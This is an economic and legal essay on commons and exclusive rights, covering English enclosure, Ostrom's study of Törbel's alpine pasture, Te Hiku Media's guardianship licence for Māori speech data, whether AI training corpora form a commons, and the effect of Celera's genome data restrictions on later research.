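Jane Humphries, an economic historian, argued that common rights were worth a good deal to working people. Historians had tended to treat these rights as trivial, partly because much of what a family took from the common was never bought or sold. Humphries therefore estimated its value in money. She used local prices where people traded grazing rights, or milk and fuel from the common, and the prices of similar goods where they did not.

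Women and children did most of this work, minding the cow, gathering fuel and gleaning after the harvest. A family that gleaned hard might collect enough grain for its bread through the winter. Humphries cites a writer of the time who thought gleaning especially valuable because the amount gathered did not depend on how good the harvest was, so it helped most in years when bread was expensive.

Women could earn very little in wages instead. The historian Keith Snell puts their average earnings in four south-eastern counties at £5.20 in 1801–5, about a tenth of what a 20-acre farm brought in. Humphries concluded that when families lost the use of the common, they came to depend on wages, and wives came to depend on their husbands' earnings. Some employers approved of this change. Joseph Plymley, who reported on farming in Shropshire, complained that the commons gave labourers "a sort of independence"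 and led them to miss days of work.

Leigh Shaw-Taylor, a Cambridge historian, doubted that most labourers had ever had such rights. In *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), he traced who held pasture rights in ten settlements in the south and east Midlands. Most labourers there had none before enclosure, so the loss of pasture rights cannot explain why they depended on wages.

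Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, reached a similar conclusion for the whole country, using land owned by charities as a sample. They estimated that common land made up 27% of England in 1600. Most of it was stinted (limited to a fixed number of animals for each right), so people without a right could not use it. Uncultivated common that the landless poor could use made up 4% of the land, and most of this common was of little value. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *Who had access to common land?*, allows for more common land in earlier times, perhaps half of England and Wales in 1500, compared with Clark and Clark's estimate of a third of England. But he too rejects the idea that the whole village could use the common land, calling it "highly misleading".

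These findings conflict less than they seem to. Shaw-Taylor counted legal rights to graze animals, while Humphries valued what families actually took, including fuel and gleaned grain to which they might have had no legal right. In her notes, she quotes an earlier historian, J. D. Chambers, who warned that cottagers with only customary use do not appear in enclosure awards or tax returns. Clark and Clark's 4% is a share of land, and even a small heath can supply many households with furze to burn.

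What labourers could lose from enclosure also depended on where they lived. The Midland villages that Shaw-Taylor studied were not typical of areas with extensive moor or heath. According to Humphries, every established household in the Yorkshire townships that June Sheppard surveyed could use the waste. Labourers there could therefore lose the use of the waste, which labourers in arable Midland villages had never had.

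Shaw-Taylor's evidence on cows is more direct than Humphries's, and it is hard to see how the typical labourer in his ten settlements could have lost a cow to an enclosure Act. The loss of fuel supports Humphries better, because few labourers could have replaced it without spending wages. Gleaning is a weaker example, since it took place on arable land whether or not that land was enclosed, and many villagers continued to glean after enclosure.

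The clearest losers were people who kept a cow and were slightly better off than labourers. Young himself came to think that losing pasture for cows was the root of the poor's troubles. *‘The Bull is Half the Herd’*, an Oxford working paper on property rights between 1750 and 1850, explains why a small plot was poor compensation. A cow must calve to give milk, so her keeper needs the use of a bull, and few people with only a few acres could keep both. Even commoners who received some land at enclosure ended up worse off, by the paper's estimate of the acreage they needed.

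Women may also have lost wages. *Greater land size but also inequality?*, a student working paper by Duan at the London School of Economics, compares women's and men's farm pay between 1750 and 1850 with the proportion of land enclosed. Duan finds that enclosure lowered women's pay relative to men's, especially in the arable south-east, and attributes this to large enclosed farms concentrating on grain and hiring men for the season, which left less work for women in dairying and in the fields. The analysis is a first attempt and takes its pay figures from other historians, but it suggests that women could lose paid work at the same time as they lost the common.

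### Did enclosure fill the factories?

Karl Marx thought enclosure helped create the industrial working class by "setting free" country people, who then had to find work in factories. Heldring and colleagues tested this with the 1851 census, which recorded where people were born and where they lived. About 5% of parishes had sent an unusually large share of their migrants to the industrial north (Lancashire, Cheshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire), and enclosure by Act was associated with a three-percentage-point higher chance of being one of these parishes.

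But migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing, even if they had moved north. Most people moved a short distance, and Parliament had enclosed much of the Midlands and the north, so the nearest towns were often industrial. Allen had already found that the south Midlands supplied few workers to the northern factories. Enclosure does seem to have pushed people off the land, as Marx said, but where they went depended on what was nearby, and many did not end up in a factory.

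Some industry grew up in the enclosed parishes themselves. Manufacturing employed about 3% of men in the average parish in 1831, and about one percentage point more in parishes with an enclosure Act. This correlation could partly reflect the same geography.

### How output can rise while wages fall

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman proved that turning an open-access resource into private property can raise total output and still make every worker poorer. Cohen and Weitzman (1975) applied the result to English enclosure, hoping to show that Marx's account made economic sense. The argument works even if no one cheats and the owner has no special power over wages.

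On an open common, everyone takes an equal share of the yield, so newcomers keep arriving as long as that share is better than the pay elsewhere, even if they add less than they receive. A private owner hires another worker only if that worker adds at least as much as the wage.

Suppose a district has 12 workers. If L of them use the common, it yields 20L − L² in total, so each gets 20 − L. The other M workers have jobs elsewhere that each pay 14 − M, because each additional worker there produces less than the one before.

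Under open access, people move until both kinds of work pay the same, so 20 − L = 14 − M. Since L and M add up to 12, L is 9, M is 3, and everyone earns 11. The common yields 99. With only eight workers it would have yielded 96, so the ninth adds 3 but earns 11, while the other eight each earn 1 less. The jobs elsewhere produce 37.5 (the area under the line 14 − M, from 0 to 3), so total output is 136.5.

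Now one person becomes the owner, pays the going wage and keeps what is left. An extra worker adds 20 − 2L to the yield, so the owner hires until this equals the wage, which happens when L is 6. The other six workers compete for jobs elsewhere, which brings the wage down to 8. The common now yields 84, of which the owner pays 48 in wages and keeps 36 as rent. The jobs elsewhere produce 66.

| | Open access | Private owner |
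|---|---:|---:|
| Workers on the common | 9 | 6 |
| Workers elsewhere | 3 | 6 |
| Wage | 11 | 8 |
| Total wages | 132 | 96 |
| Rent to the owner | 0 | 36 |
| Income of other employers after wages | 4.5 | 18 |
| Total output | 136.5 | 150 |

Output has risen by 13.5 because three people have left a crowded common for work where they add more. Every worker has lost 3, including those who never used the common, because the people who left it now compete with them for jobs. This gain in output depends on the common being crowded. A text is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, so keeping readers away from it would bring no such gain.

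The gainers could afford to compensate the workers. The owner and the other employers have together gained 49.5, and the workers have lost 36. Paying each worker 3 would bring them all back to 11 and leave 13.5 over. But the owner's rent would only just cover these payments, so the owner would gain only if part of the money came from the other employers, who had benefited from cheaper labour without doing anything themselves.

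Nothing in the market makes either of them pay compensation. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *The distributive impact of privatization* sets out the proof with a simple diagram and quotes Weitzman's conclusion that workers may have good reason to oppose such reforms "unless they get a specific kickback in one form or another". Compensation has to come from a law or a bargain, and an enclosure Act compensated only people with a recognised right.

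The example also shows how an owner might enclose land that would be better left open. Suppose fences cost 20. The owner still gains 16 after paying for them, but the fences cost more than the 13.5 of extra output, so the district is worse off. If the law made the owner alone compensate everyone in full, the owner would refuse to enclose even with cheap fences, though total output would rise by more than the fences cost. Baker and Conning find both too much and too little enclosure in a more general model, and warn that correcting one failure while ignoring the others can make things worse.

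Weitzman's workers lose in every case because he assumes that enclosure leaves farming methods unchanged. If the owner also improves the land, demand for labour rises and wages may recover. If the common becomes 45% more productive, as in the estimate for wheat, the owner hires about seven workers at a wage of about 8.9, still well below 11, and the rent nearly doubles to about 69. These numbers depend on the example, and a large enough improvement would leave workers better off. De Meza and Gould (1987) found several kinds of case in which everyone who loses free access gains in the end, even without compensation.

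The model fits real English commons imperfectly. Cohen and Weitzman assume that anyone willing to work can join a village and take an equal share, but Clark and Clark found that most commons were closed to people without rights to use them. Suppose the villagers in the example had limited the common to six people. Each of the six would have earned 14, the other six workers would have earned 8, and total output would already have been 150. If an owner then took the common without compensation, output would not rise. The six commoners' earnings would drop from 14 to 8 each, the owner would collect the 36 they had lost, and the other workers would still earn 8.

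This version fits two findings that the open-access version cannot explain. Allen found that rents rose with hardly any gain in productivity, and Shaw-Taylor found labourers who had no rights to lose. Most parishes were probably somewhere in between, with rules that prevented some but not all of the crowding. The better those rules worked, the more of the owner's new rent came from what the commoners lost.

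## Communities that govern what they share: Törbel's pastures and Māori speech recordings

If villagers limit their own grazing, a pasture doesn't need an owner to prevent overgrazing. The best-known argument about commons, Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), assumes that they won't. Hardin accepted that war, poaching and disease might keep herds small enough for the grass to last, perhaps for centuries, but he thought that once those checks ended, the herders would ruin a pasture "open to all".

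Suppose ten herders each keep ten cows, and each cow gives 200 litres of milk a month, minus one litre for every cow on the pasture. With 100 cows, each cow gives 100 litres and each herder gets 1,000. If one herder adds an eleventh cow, every cow's milk drops to 99 litres. He now gets 1,089 litres, a gain of 89, while the other nine herders lose 10 each, or 90 in total. If all ten add a cow, each ends up with 990 litres, less than at the start, yet each would still gain by adding a twelfth. They would go on until they had about 18 cows each and little more than a third of the milk they began with.

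Hardin's herders have no rules and care only about their own gain. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, identify this strict self-interest as the assumption behind his analysis. People who accepted his argument usually saw two remedies, private ownership and state control. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, quotes the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, who thought that private property in grazing land solved the problem "at one stroke". Ostrom replied that herders could often solve it themselves. She argued that even selfish people have reason to keep their promises when they farm the same plots all their lives and expect their grandchildren to farm them too.

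### The alp at Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. Ostrom took her account of it from the American anthropologist Robert Netting. Families own their gardens, grain plots and hay meadows privately, but share the high summer pasture, called the alp, as well as the forest, waste land, irrigation channels and paths.

In 1483 Törbel's residents formed an association to regulate the alp and the other common land. Someone who bought land in the village gained a right to the alp only if the existing members admitted him. A regulation of 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the alp as he could feed through the winter, and Netting found villagers still enforcing it in the 1970s.

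Under the winter rule, a herder can add the eleventh cow in the example only if he has enough hay to feed it, and families grow their hay on their own meadows. A family with more meadow can therefore send more cows, so the alp is neither open to all nor shared equally.

A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit, and the official kept half of the fine. Cheating was hard because hired herdsmen looked after all the cows together and someone had to count them on arrival. The count determined how much cheese each family would receive at the end of the summer, and usually how much work the family owed on the roads or on corrals that avalanches had damaged.

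Villagers divide timber in a similar way. The forester marks the trees that are ready, teams from the eligible households cut them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles, and the households draw lots for the piles. Since no one knows beforehand which pile will be theirs, no one gains by making one better than the rest.

### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom compared Törbel with other long-lived commons in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. Their detailed rules differed a great deal, but she found eight underlying features, which she called design principles. The last applies only to larger systems.

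1. The resource and the group of people who may use it have clear boundaries. Törbel recorded the limits of its common land by 1507 and let only citizens use it. If outsiders could bring cattle too, members would have less reason to repair the roads or manure the grass.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people contribute in proportion to what they take. Neighbouring irrigation districts in Spain had quite different rules, partly because only Alicante could store much water behind a dam.
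3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. All of Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes. When labour became more expensive, Swiss villages that required unanimity were slower to adapt than the others.
4. Users monitor one another, or the monitors answer to them. Where farmers take turns to irrigate, the next farmer waits beside the one who is finishing, so each can stop the other from taking extra water.
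5. Penalties start small and grow with serious or repeated offences. Ostrom reasoned that a heavy fine on someone in unusual trouble would cause resentment, while a light one would still remind the offender that others were watching. In the 1930s depression nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka took wood illegally. Inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, and the commons survived. Törbel fits this principle less well, because its fines for extra cows were substantial.
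6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Even a rule that each farmer must send one person for a day's work leaves room to argue about whether a child counts.
7. The government lets users make their own rules. Swiss authorities accept the alp associations' statutes, whereas the English Parliament would end a parish's common rights at the request of the owners of most of its land.
8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation associations ran their own affairs and jointly rebuilt a dam that the river destroyed every year, sometimes three or four times. In 1980 the average member owed about 39 days of unpaid work and missed only about two of them.

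### How far the evidence goes

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, the youngest for more than 100 years and the oldest for more than 1,000. A few such cases refute the idea that a shared pasture must fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often villagers who try to run one succeed. Ostrom called her list of eight features "quite speculative" and did not claim that a commons needed all of them to survive. Törbel's grazing rules may only partly explain why its pastures lasted, since late marriage, celibacy and emigration kept down the number of people who needed the land.

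Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the list against 91 later studies, which included 77 detailed cases. They counted a case in favour of a principle if the users followed it and managed the resource successfully, or did not follow it and failed. For every principle, the cases in favour outnumbered the cases against by at least two to one. But the principles may not have caused the success, because neighbours who already trust each other will find it easier to hold meetings and agree on fines.

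Success here meant that the resource lasted, even if it could have produced more. Ostrom said she did not claim her cases were "optimal". In the Philippine federation, the associations could have grown more crops by sending extra water downstream, without loss to the farmers upstream. Ostrom suggests they might not have wanted to because members who received more water might then owe more work than they could manage, which could break up the organisation.

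Heldring and colleagues conclude that English villagers managed shared resources inefficiently. That conclusion is about output, so it could be true even of commons that would have lasted for centuries more. Netting thought common ownership worked best where yields were low and unreliable and there was little scope for improvement, which also makes the two sets of findings easier to reconcile. Those conditions fit an alpine pasture much better than a wheat field, and Törbel's farmers kept their grain plots private.

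### When the shared thing is knowledge

Users of a pasture must divide the grass, which Ostrom called appropriation, and maintain the roads and soil, which she called provision. A text needs only provision, in the form of the hosting, curation and checking that Garrido-Merchán describes. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom extended the study of commons to knowledge on this basis in 2007.

The legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg turned this approach into a method for case studies. They observed that a cultural commons lacks the natural boundaries of a valley, so people have to construct them, and that the sharing arrangement often produces what people share. Unlike the grass on Törbel's alp, the entries in an online dictionary exist only because people write them. A researcher using their method asks who contributes, how the group drew its boundaries, how open it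 is to outsiders and what it produces.

A knowledge commons can therefore fail without anyone overusing it. It could have millions of readers and still decay because too few people add to it or correct it.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster that represents five iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. It grew out of a long political struggle for Māori control over media and began work in 1990 (Harley 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*). By 2017 its staff had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. Te Hiku decided to build transcription software, which required many recordings of people reading known phrases.

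The station first explained the project to the elders and invited them in to read aloud. It then ran a public campaign to reach children, second-language learners and other speakers. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and provided over 300 hours of speech. That averages about seven minutes each. Yochai Benkler argued that volunteers work together best when they can divide a job into small pieces that are easy to combine, and reading phrases aloud fits that description well.

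The resulting model is 92% accurate on Māori speech and 82% accurate on bilingual speech, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Te Hiku also built Rongo, a pronunciation app. Te Hiku's technology chief, Mahelona, explains in the presentation *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022) that learners read a sentence and the software gives feedback on each character.

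Te Hiku Media shares its tools and data under a Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) License. Its basic condition is that people may use the data only for the benefit of Māori. Kukutai (2024) reports that users of Te Hiku's speech service may not use it for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own collections of Māori text or speech. The *Kaitiakitanga License* has a separate version for each tool. For the transcription service, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian. For Rongo, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of learners' speech and may use it to improve its own models.

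These terms are deliberately much stricter than an ordinary open licence. Te Hiku argues that colonisation held back Māori people's ability to develop technology, and that simply opening everything up would let others colonise them "digitally". Outsiders with more money and computers would get most of the benefit. The argument is plausible for a small language, where a few hundred hours of good recordings can be a real advantage.

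Te Hiku satisfies some of Ostrom's principles better than others. It has a definite resource, a community the resource is supposed to serve, and rules about use. It also has some official recognition, since a New Zealand government team asked permission to use the licence for its own cultural content, as the team explains in Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. But Te Hiku says the licence will evolve "as we see fit", so Te Hiku is more like a trustee than like Törbel's voting citizens. It also depends on outside money, whereas Törbel's cattle owners maintained the alp with their own labour. Papa Reo, Te Hiku's project to help other small language communities build similar tools, is a seven-year programme with government funding.

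### The objection to outside models

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a multilingual speech recognition model that anyone could download. The Papa Reo team called it "another case study in Colonisation". Willison (2023) quotes the team's main questions about Whisper and a similar project: where the developers got their indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result openly. Papa Reo's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* still listed this critique among the team's resources in October 2023.

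OpenAI published Whisper's weights, as Rhea Myers thinks companies should. Publishing them did not address the team's objection, which was that the people whose speech was used to train the model should have decided whether anyone could build or release it.

It is harder to say what Māori speakers lost, since training on a recording takes no words away from them. One possible loss is the quality of the spoken language. In Māori, *keke* means cake, *kēkē* means armpit and *kekē* means to creak, so a machine that gets vowel length wrong produces a different word. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that global companies set a lower standard for pronunciation and did not involve proficient speakers in making their tools. If learners copied the machines' mistakes, the companies would damage the language.

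This complaint has since weakened for written Māori. By May 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could all write the standard form of the language fluently. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, accepts that the models work well but objects that the companies took the data "with no input from us". He is concerned about who controls how Māori knowledge passes to the next generation, so a better model from the same companies would not satisfy him.

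Te Hiku has not softened its position. At a business forum in Melbourne in late October 2025, Jones said that there is "no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data" and that each community must control its own data. He proposed a network of small computing centres that Indigenous communities would own. His claim about data is true of Māori-language models, but it is an exaggeration if he meant it literally, since a company could build an English model without any Māori text.

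In 2026 Te Hiku's speech model was still under the guardianship licence, and other Māori groups were making similar plans. Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings by one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. When 68 fluent speakers tried to distinguish the synthetic voice from Katipa's, they were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but that in Māori terms she protects it for her descendants. He is therefore discussing with her three iwi how they could become its guardians. A local company has donated hosting and computing for one year, after which they will have to be paid for.

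*Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a planned network where Māori organisations can store data independently of the government's systems. In November, the technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori should treat data as a living treasure that people look after but do not own (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

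A guardianship licence can protect recordings that a community keeps on its own computers. It gives much less protection to the Māori text and audio that companies have already collected from the web. Chatbots can write fluent Māori, which suggests that this material was enough to train them in the written language. Te Hiku's power to withhold its recordings will probably matter less as outside models improve, but it may still matter for dialects and for speech, where good recordings are scarce.

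### Is a training corpus a commons?

The training corpus of a large language model has few of the features Ostrom found. Anyone can add to the web, and any company with enough computers can copy much of it, so neither the contributors nor the users form a definite group. Each company chooses what to include, within whatever limits the courts set, and the people who wrote the material have no vote. They often can't monitor how it is used, because many companies keep their datasets secret. No general rule requires a company to help with upkeep in proportion to what it takes. A writer who objects may have to bring a lawsuit, which is slower and more expensive than the hearings Ostrom described.

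Communities can write their own licences, as Te Hiku did. But if a court decides that training needs no permission from copyright owners, a copyright licence cannot forbid it. Communities would then have to rely on contracts with the people they give access to, or keep their material off the open web.

Garrido-Merchán argues for treating a corpus as a commons. He says that people can construct its boundaries, as they do for any knowledge commons, and that maintaining it requires rules about who contributes. He also points to groups that already govern parts of AI collectively. In a data cooperative, members control the data they pool, as they would a credit union. In a data trust, a trustee manages the data and must act in the interests of the people it describes. The BigScience workshop, a large research collaboration, trained an openly licensed language model on a public supercomputer.

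These examples show that people can build an AI commons if they set out to, but not that a corpus becomes one when a company copies the web. Garrido-Merchán's test for a commons is whether a group holds the decision rights collectively, and by that test a corpus that one company assembles and controls is closer to private property. He also warns that a commons is unstable if its members can take without contributing, which is roughly what a company does when it copies a volunteer archive and gives nothing back.

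Open access better describes the web material from which companies make these corpora, though imperfectly, since copyright still applies to much of it and some comes from communities with detailed rules of their own, such as free-software projects and Wikipedia. No organisation covers all these communities and can bargain with the companies. Ostrom mentions a similar problem in Switzerland, where overgrazing was rare but sometimes occurred when several villages used the same alp without common rules, so a pasture could suffer even if each village was well run.

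Williams's picture of a single information commons is therefore hard to use as the basis for a claim. A free-software project or an iwi can name its members and point to the rule a company ignored. Someone claiming a share for all of humanity cannot do either, because humanity never set any rules for using its culture and has no outsiders to exclude. Törbel's citizens could defend their alp because it belonged only to them, so a claim on behalf of everyone needs a different justification.

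## Exclusive rights over knowledge: the race to sequence the human genome

Long before the dispute over AI training, the legal scholar James Boyle (2003) argued in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* that governments were enclosing "the intangible commons of the mind". Patents had spread to genes and business methods, copyright lasted longer, and the European Union had given database makers a right over collections of bare facts. Supporters defended these changes much as landowners had defended enclosure, by saying that nobody would invest without exclusive control.

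Boyle thought that knowledge differs from land because it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. It therefore needs no owner to protect it from overuse, only some way to pay the people who produce it. People also make new knowledge largely out of old knowledge, so a right that rewards one inventor raises the next inventor's costs.

Boyle also warned about claims on facts and ideas, which copyright had traditionally left free. He thought the new rights were weakening this limit.

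The comparison with land is loose in one respect, because enclosure ended uses that villagers already had, whereas a new patent or database right often covers something that nobody could use until its owner produced it. The human genome is a good test because it partly fits both cases. Everyone carries the sequence in their cells, but nobody could read it until the 1990s, when a public project and then a private company began to sequence the same genes under opposite rules.

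### One genome, two sets of rules

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a long molecule made of four kinds of chemical unit, written as A, C, G and T. Sequencing a gene means working out the order of those units. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began in 1990 and was due to finish by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories followed the "Bermuda rules", which required them to post each new sequence on an open website within 24 hours.

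In May 1998 a new company, Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project then brought its deadline forward to 2003 and promised an early draft. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped sequencing at that point, while the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced all the genes Celera had.

Celera's draft combined its own results with data that the public project had posted, and the two sides quarrelled for years over how much the draft depended on that data. In *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, Maher describes how three leaders of the public project attacked Celera's results. *Celera defends human sequence* (Genome Biology, 2004) reports that a new paper from Celera's side threatened to restart the argument. The Bermuda rules set no conditions on reuse, so Celera did not break them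 by building a product partly from free data and selling access to it.

Copyright does not cover facts about nature, so Celera relied on contracts. Anyone could view the sequence on its website or order a free DVD, but first had to agree not to redistribute the data or use them commercially. The journal *Science* normally required authors to put their data in a public database. Moore reported in *The Scientist* that the editors of *Science* had agreed to consider Celera's paper without a public deposit.

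Academics could use the data free of charge for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product that used one of Celera's genes also had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost control of a gene once the public project sequenced it, and its customers knew this would happen within about two years. Venter said the drug companies paid anyway because they "didn't want to wait for it."

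### Research on Celera's genes

Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010, revised 2013) used this episode to measure how exclusive rights affect later research. Williams compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001, about 6% of all known genes, with 2,851 genes that the public project had sequenced that year. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers on it up to 2009. She also checked whether researchers had linked the gene to a disease or other trait, and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it.

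| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| A firmly established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps are large, but Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. Some public laboratories had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Heidi Williams therefore used the number of papers published on each gene before 2001 to estimate how promising it was. When she allowed for this, the gap in later papers fell from 0.88 per gene to 0.33, so more than half of the raw difference was probably not caused by Celera's terms.

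She also followed the same genes over time. Scientists published about 0.11 more papers a year on a gene once it left Celera's control, while the average for all genes was 0.24 papers a year. The increase lasted, whereas there would have been only a short burst if scientists had been holding back finished papers until the restriction ended.

Perhaps her most convincing comparison is among Celera's own genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes came first. The yearly number of papers on the later group soon caught up. But scientists continued to know less about what those genes did through 2009, when her data ended. The gap was about as large as a permanent loss of one year's research would explain.

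Heidi Williams estimates the overall reduction at 20 to 30%. That is a reasonable middle figure, but her individual estimates range from 12% to about 66%, depending on the outcome and the method. The highest estimate does not adjust for how promising each gene was.

In principle, Celera should have wanted its customers to succeed, since it could have taken a share of their profits. She suggests several reasons why deals failed. A company with an idea for a test had to reveal it to negotiate, and Celera was developing tests of its own. Licensing talks also tended to come late, after the customer had spent its research money and had little bargaining power. Academics were uneasy even though they paid nothing. One scientist did not know whether Celera's terms allowed her to share the data with her own graduate students.

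Heidi Williams's figures may overstate the total loss of research, because some scientists may have switched to other genes instead of doing less research. She also did not try to judge whether the public would have been better off without Celera, which many observers credit with speeding up the public project. If the race brought the whole genome forward by two years, the benefit extended to every gene, while the restrictions affected 6% of them for two years at most. On those numbers, Celera could easily have done more good than harm. Williams argues that, once Celera had done the work, a government could have paid it a lump sum to release the data, and the public would have had the sequence sooner without the restrictions.

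### Too many owners

A single company controlled Celera's data, but the legal scholar Michael Heller studied what happens when many owners control the same thing. In Moscow in the 1990s he noticed that shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies held rights over each shop, and any one could stop a trader from moving in. Heller called this an anticommons, a resource that people use too little because too many owners can block its use. In 1998 he and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that patents on genes and research tools could cause the same problem in medicine.

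Separate patent owners can do damage even if none of them refuses a licence. Suppose 12 laboratories could each develop a genetic test, and one drops out for every £1,000 added to the total licence fee. If the gene is free to use, all 12 go ahead. A single patent owner does best by charging £6,000, which leaves six laboratories and brings in £36,000. Suppose instead that three owners each hold a patent that every test needs. Each does best by charging £3,000, given what the others charge, so the total fee is £9,000 and only three laboratories go ahead. Together the owners collect £27,000, which is less than the single owner did, and the public gets half as many tests as it did under the single owner.

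There is some evidence that patents slow research. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, studied papers whose findings their authors had also patented. After the patent office granted the patent, other scientists cited the paper 9 to 17% less than expected. Murray, Stern and others later studied genetically engineered mice whose use the chemical company DuPont restricted, and found that citations to the related papers rose by 20 to 40% when the restrictions ended. These results, like Celera's, show that exclusive rights can discourage research, but they don't show Heller's particular claim that having many owners makes the problem worse.

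His claim found little support in interviews with 70 people at drug companies, biotechnology firms and universities, reported in a chapter of the National Academies' *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003). Patents on research tools had multiplied, but they had rarely stopped a worthwhile project. Firms bought licences, found ways around patents, moved work abroad or challenged patents in court, and many scientists ignored the patents.

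Heidi Williams herself later found, by two methods, that gene patents had on average no important effect on subsequent research or products. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Sampat and Williams linked patent applications to the exact gene sequences they claimed. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, much as Heldring and colleagues used lenient parliamentary committees to study enclosure.

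The results for patents and for Celera may differ because of how each restriction worked. A patent application publishes the sequence, so scientists can read it and continue their research without asking anyone. Celera's customers had to accept its terms before they saw the data. If so, a contract that controls access can hold back research more than a formal property right that people can ignore.

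The average could also hide serious individual cases. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other US laboratories from selling tests for those genes. In June 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA, and competitors soon offered their own tests. The ruling restored part of the limit that Boyle wanted to protect, since a natural gene sequence is a fact.

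### The 12 workers without crowding

In the earlier example with 12 workers, a private owner raised total output by keeping some of them off a crowded common. Suppose the common is now a body of knowledge, and each person who works with it produces 20, no matter how many others do too. Jobs elsewhere still pay 14 − M, where M is the number of people who take them.

No job elsewhere pays as much as 20, so all 12 people work with the knowledge and produce 240 in total. Each person adds exactly what they earn. Keeping anyone out would therefore reduce output, so the efficiency argument for an owner no longer applies.

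An owner could still make money by charging for access. The most profitable fee is 9, which leaves each user with 11. Three people leave for jobs elsewhere, which then also pay 11, and the other nine pay the owner a total of 81. Those nine produce 180 and the jobs elsewhere produce 37.5, so the district's total output is 217.5, which is 22.5 less than it would be without the fee.

Exclusive rights can still provide an incentive to create the knowledge. Suppose creating it costs 50. Without it, all 12 people crowd into the other jobs, where pay drops to 2 and total output is 96. Free access would raise each person's earnings by 18, so no one would spend 50 to create the knowledge alone, but someone who expected 81 in fees would.

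| | No knowledge | Exclusive right | Free access, paid for by taxes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People using the knowledge | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Total output | 96 | 217.5 | 240 |
| Cost of creating it | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Output after that cost | 96 | 167.5 | 190 |

In this example, an exclusive right is much better than having no knowledge, but worse than paying the creator from taxes and letting everyone use the knowledge for free. The example leaves out some problems with public payment. Officials have to guess what is worth creating, and the taxes may discourage other work. A government also can't simply cancel the right once the knowledge exists, because the next creator would expect the same treatment. Still, the only economic reason for the fee is to get the work done, so the right should be no stronger or longer than that requires.

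Botero Arcila's *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* describes training data as non-rival, but notes that law and technology can make it excludable. Training data therefore fits this version of the example much better than the crowded version. So do model weights, which anyone can copy cheaply once a company has trained the model, although running the model still uses computing time that others could have used.

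### A right to forbid training

If exclusive rights over knowledge are the enclosure, a new right to forbid AI training would extend that enclosure. Apart from passages the model memorises, training extracts facts, grammar and habits of style, which copyright does not protect. The new right might encourage future books if the money reached the people who write them, but it could not encourage the writing of books that already exist. Efficiency is not the only ground for a right, though, and authors may have a fair claim to payment for books they have already written.

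The anticommons problem Heller described would also be much worse for AI training than it was for genes. A diagnostic test might need a handful of licences, while a large training corpus contains work by millions of owners. Scientists coped with gene patents partly by ignoring them. AI companies did much the same with copyright and are now defending themselves in court. A collective licence could replace millions of separate negotiations, so the anticommons argument is strongest against a right that each owner would enforce alone.

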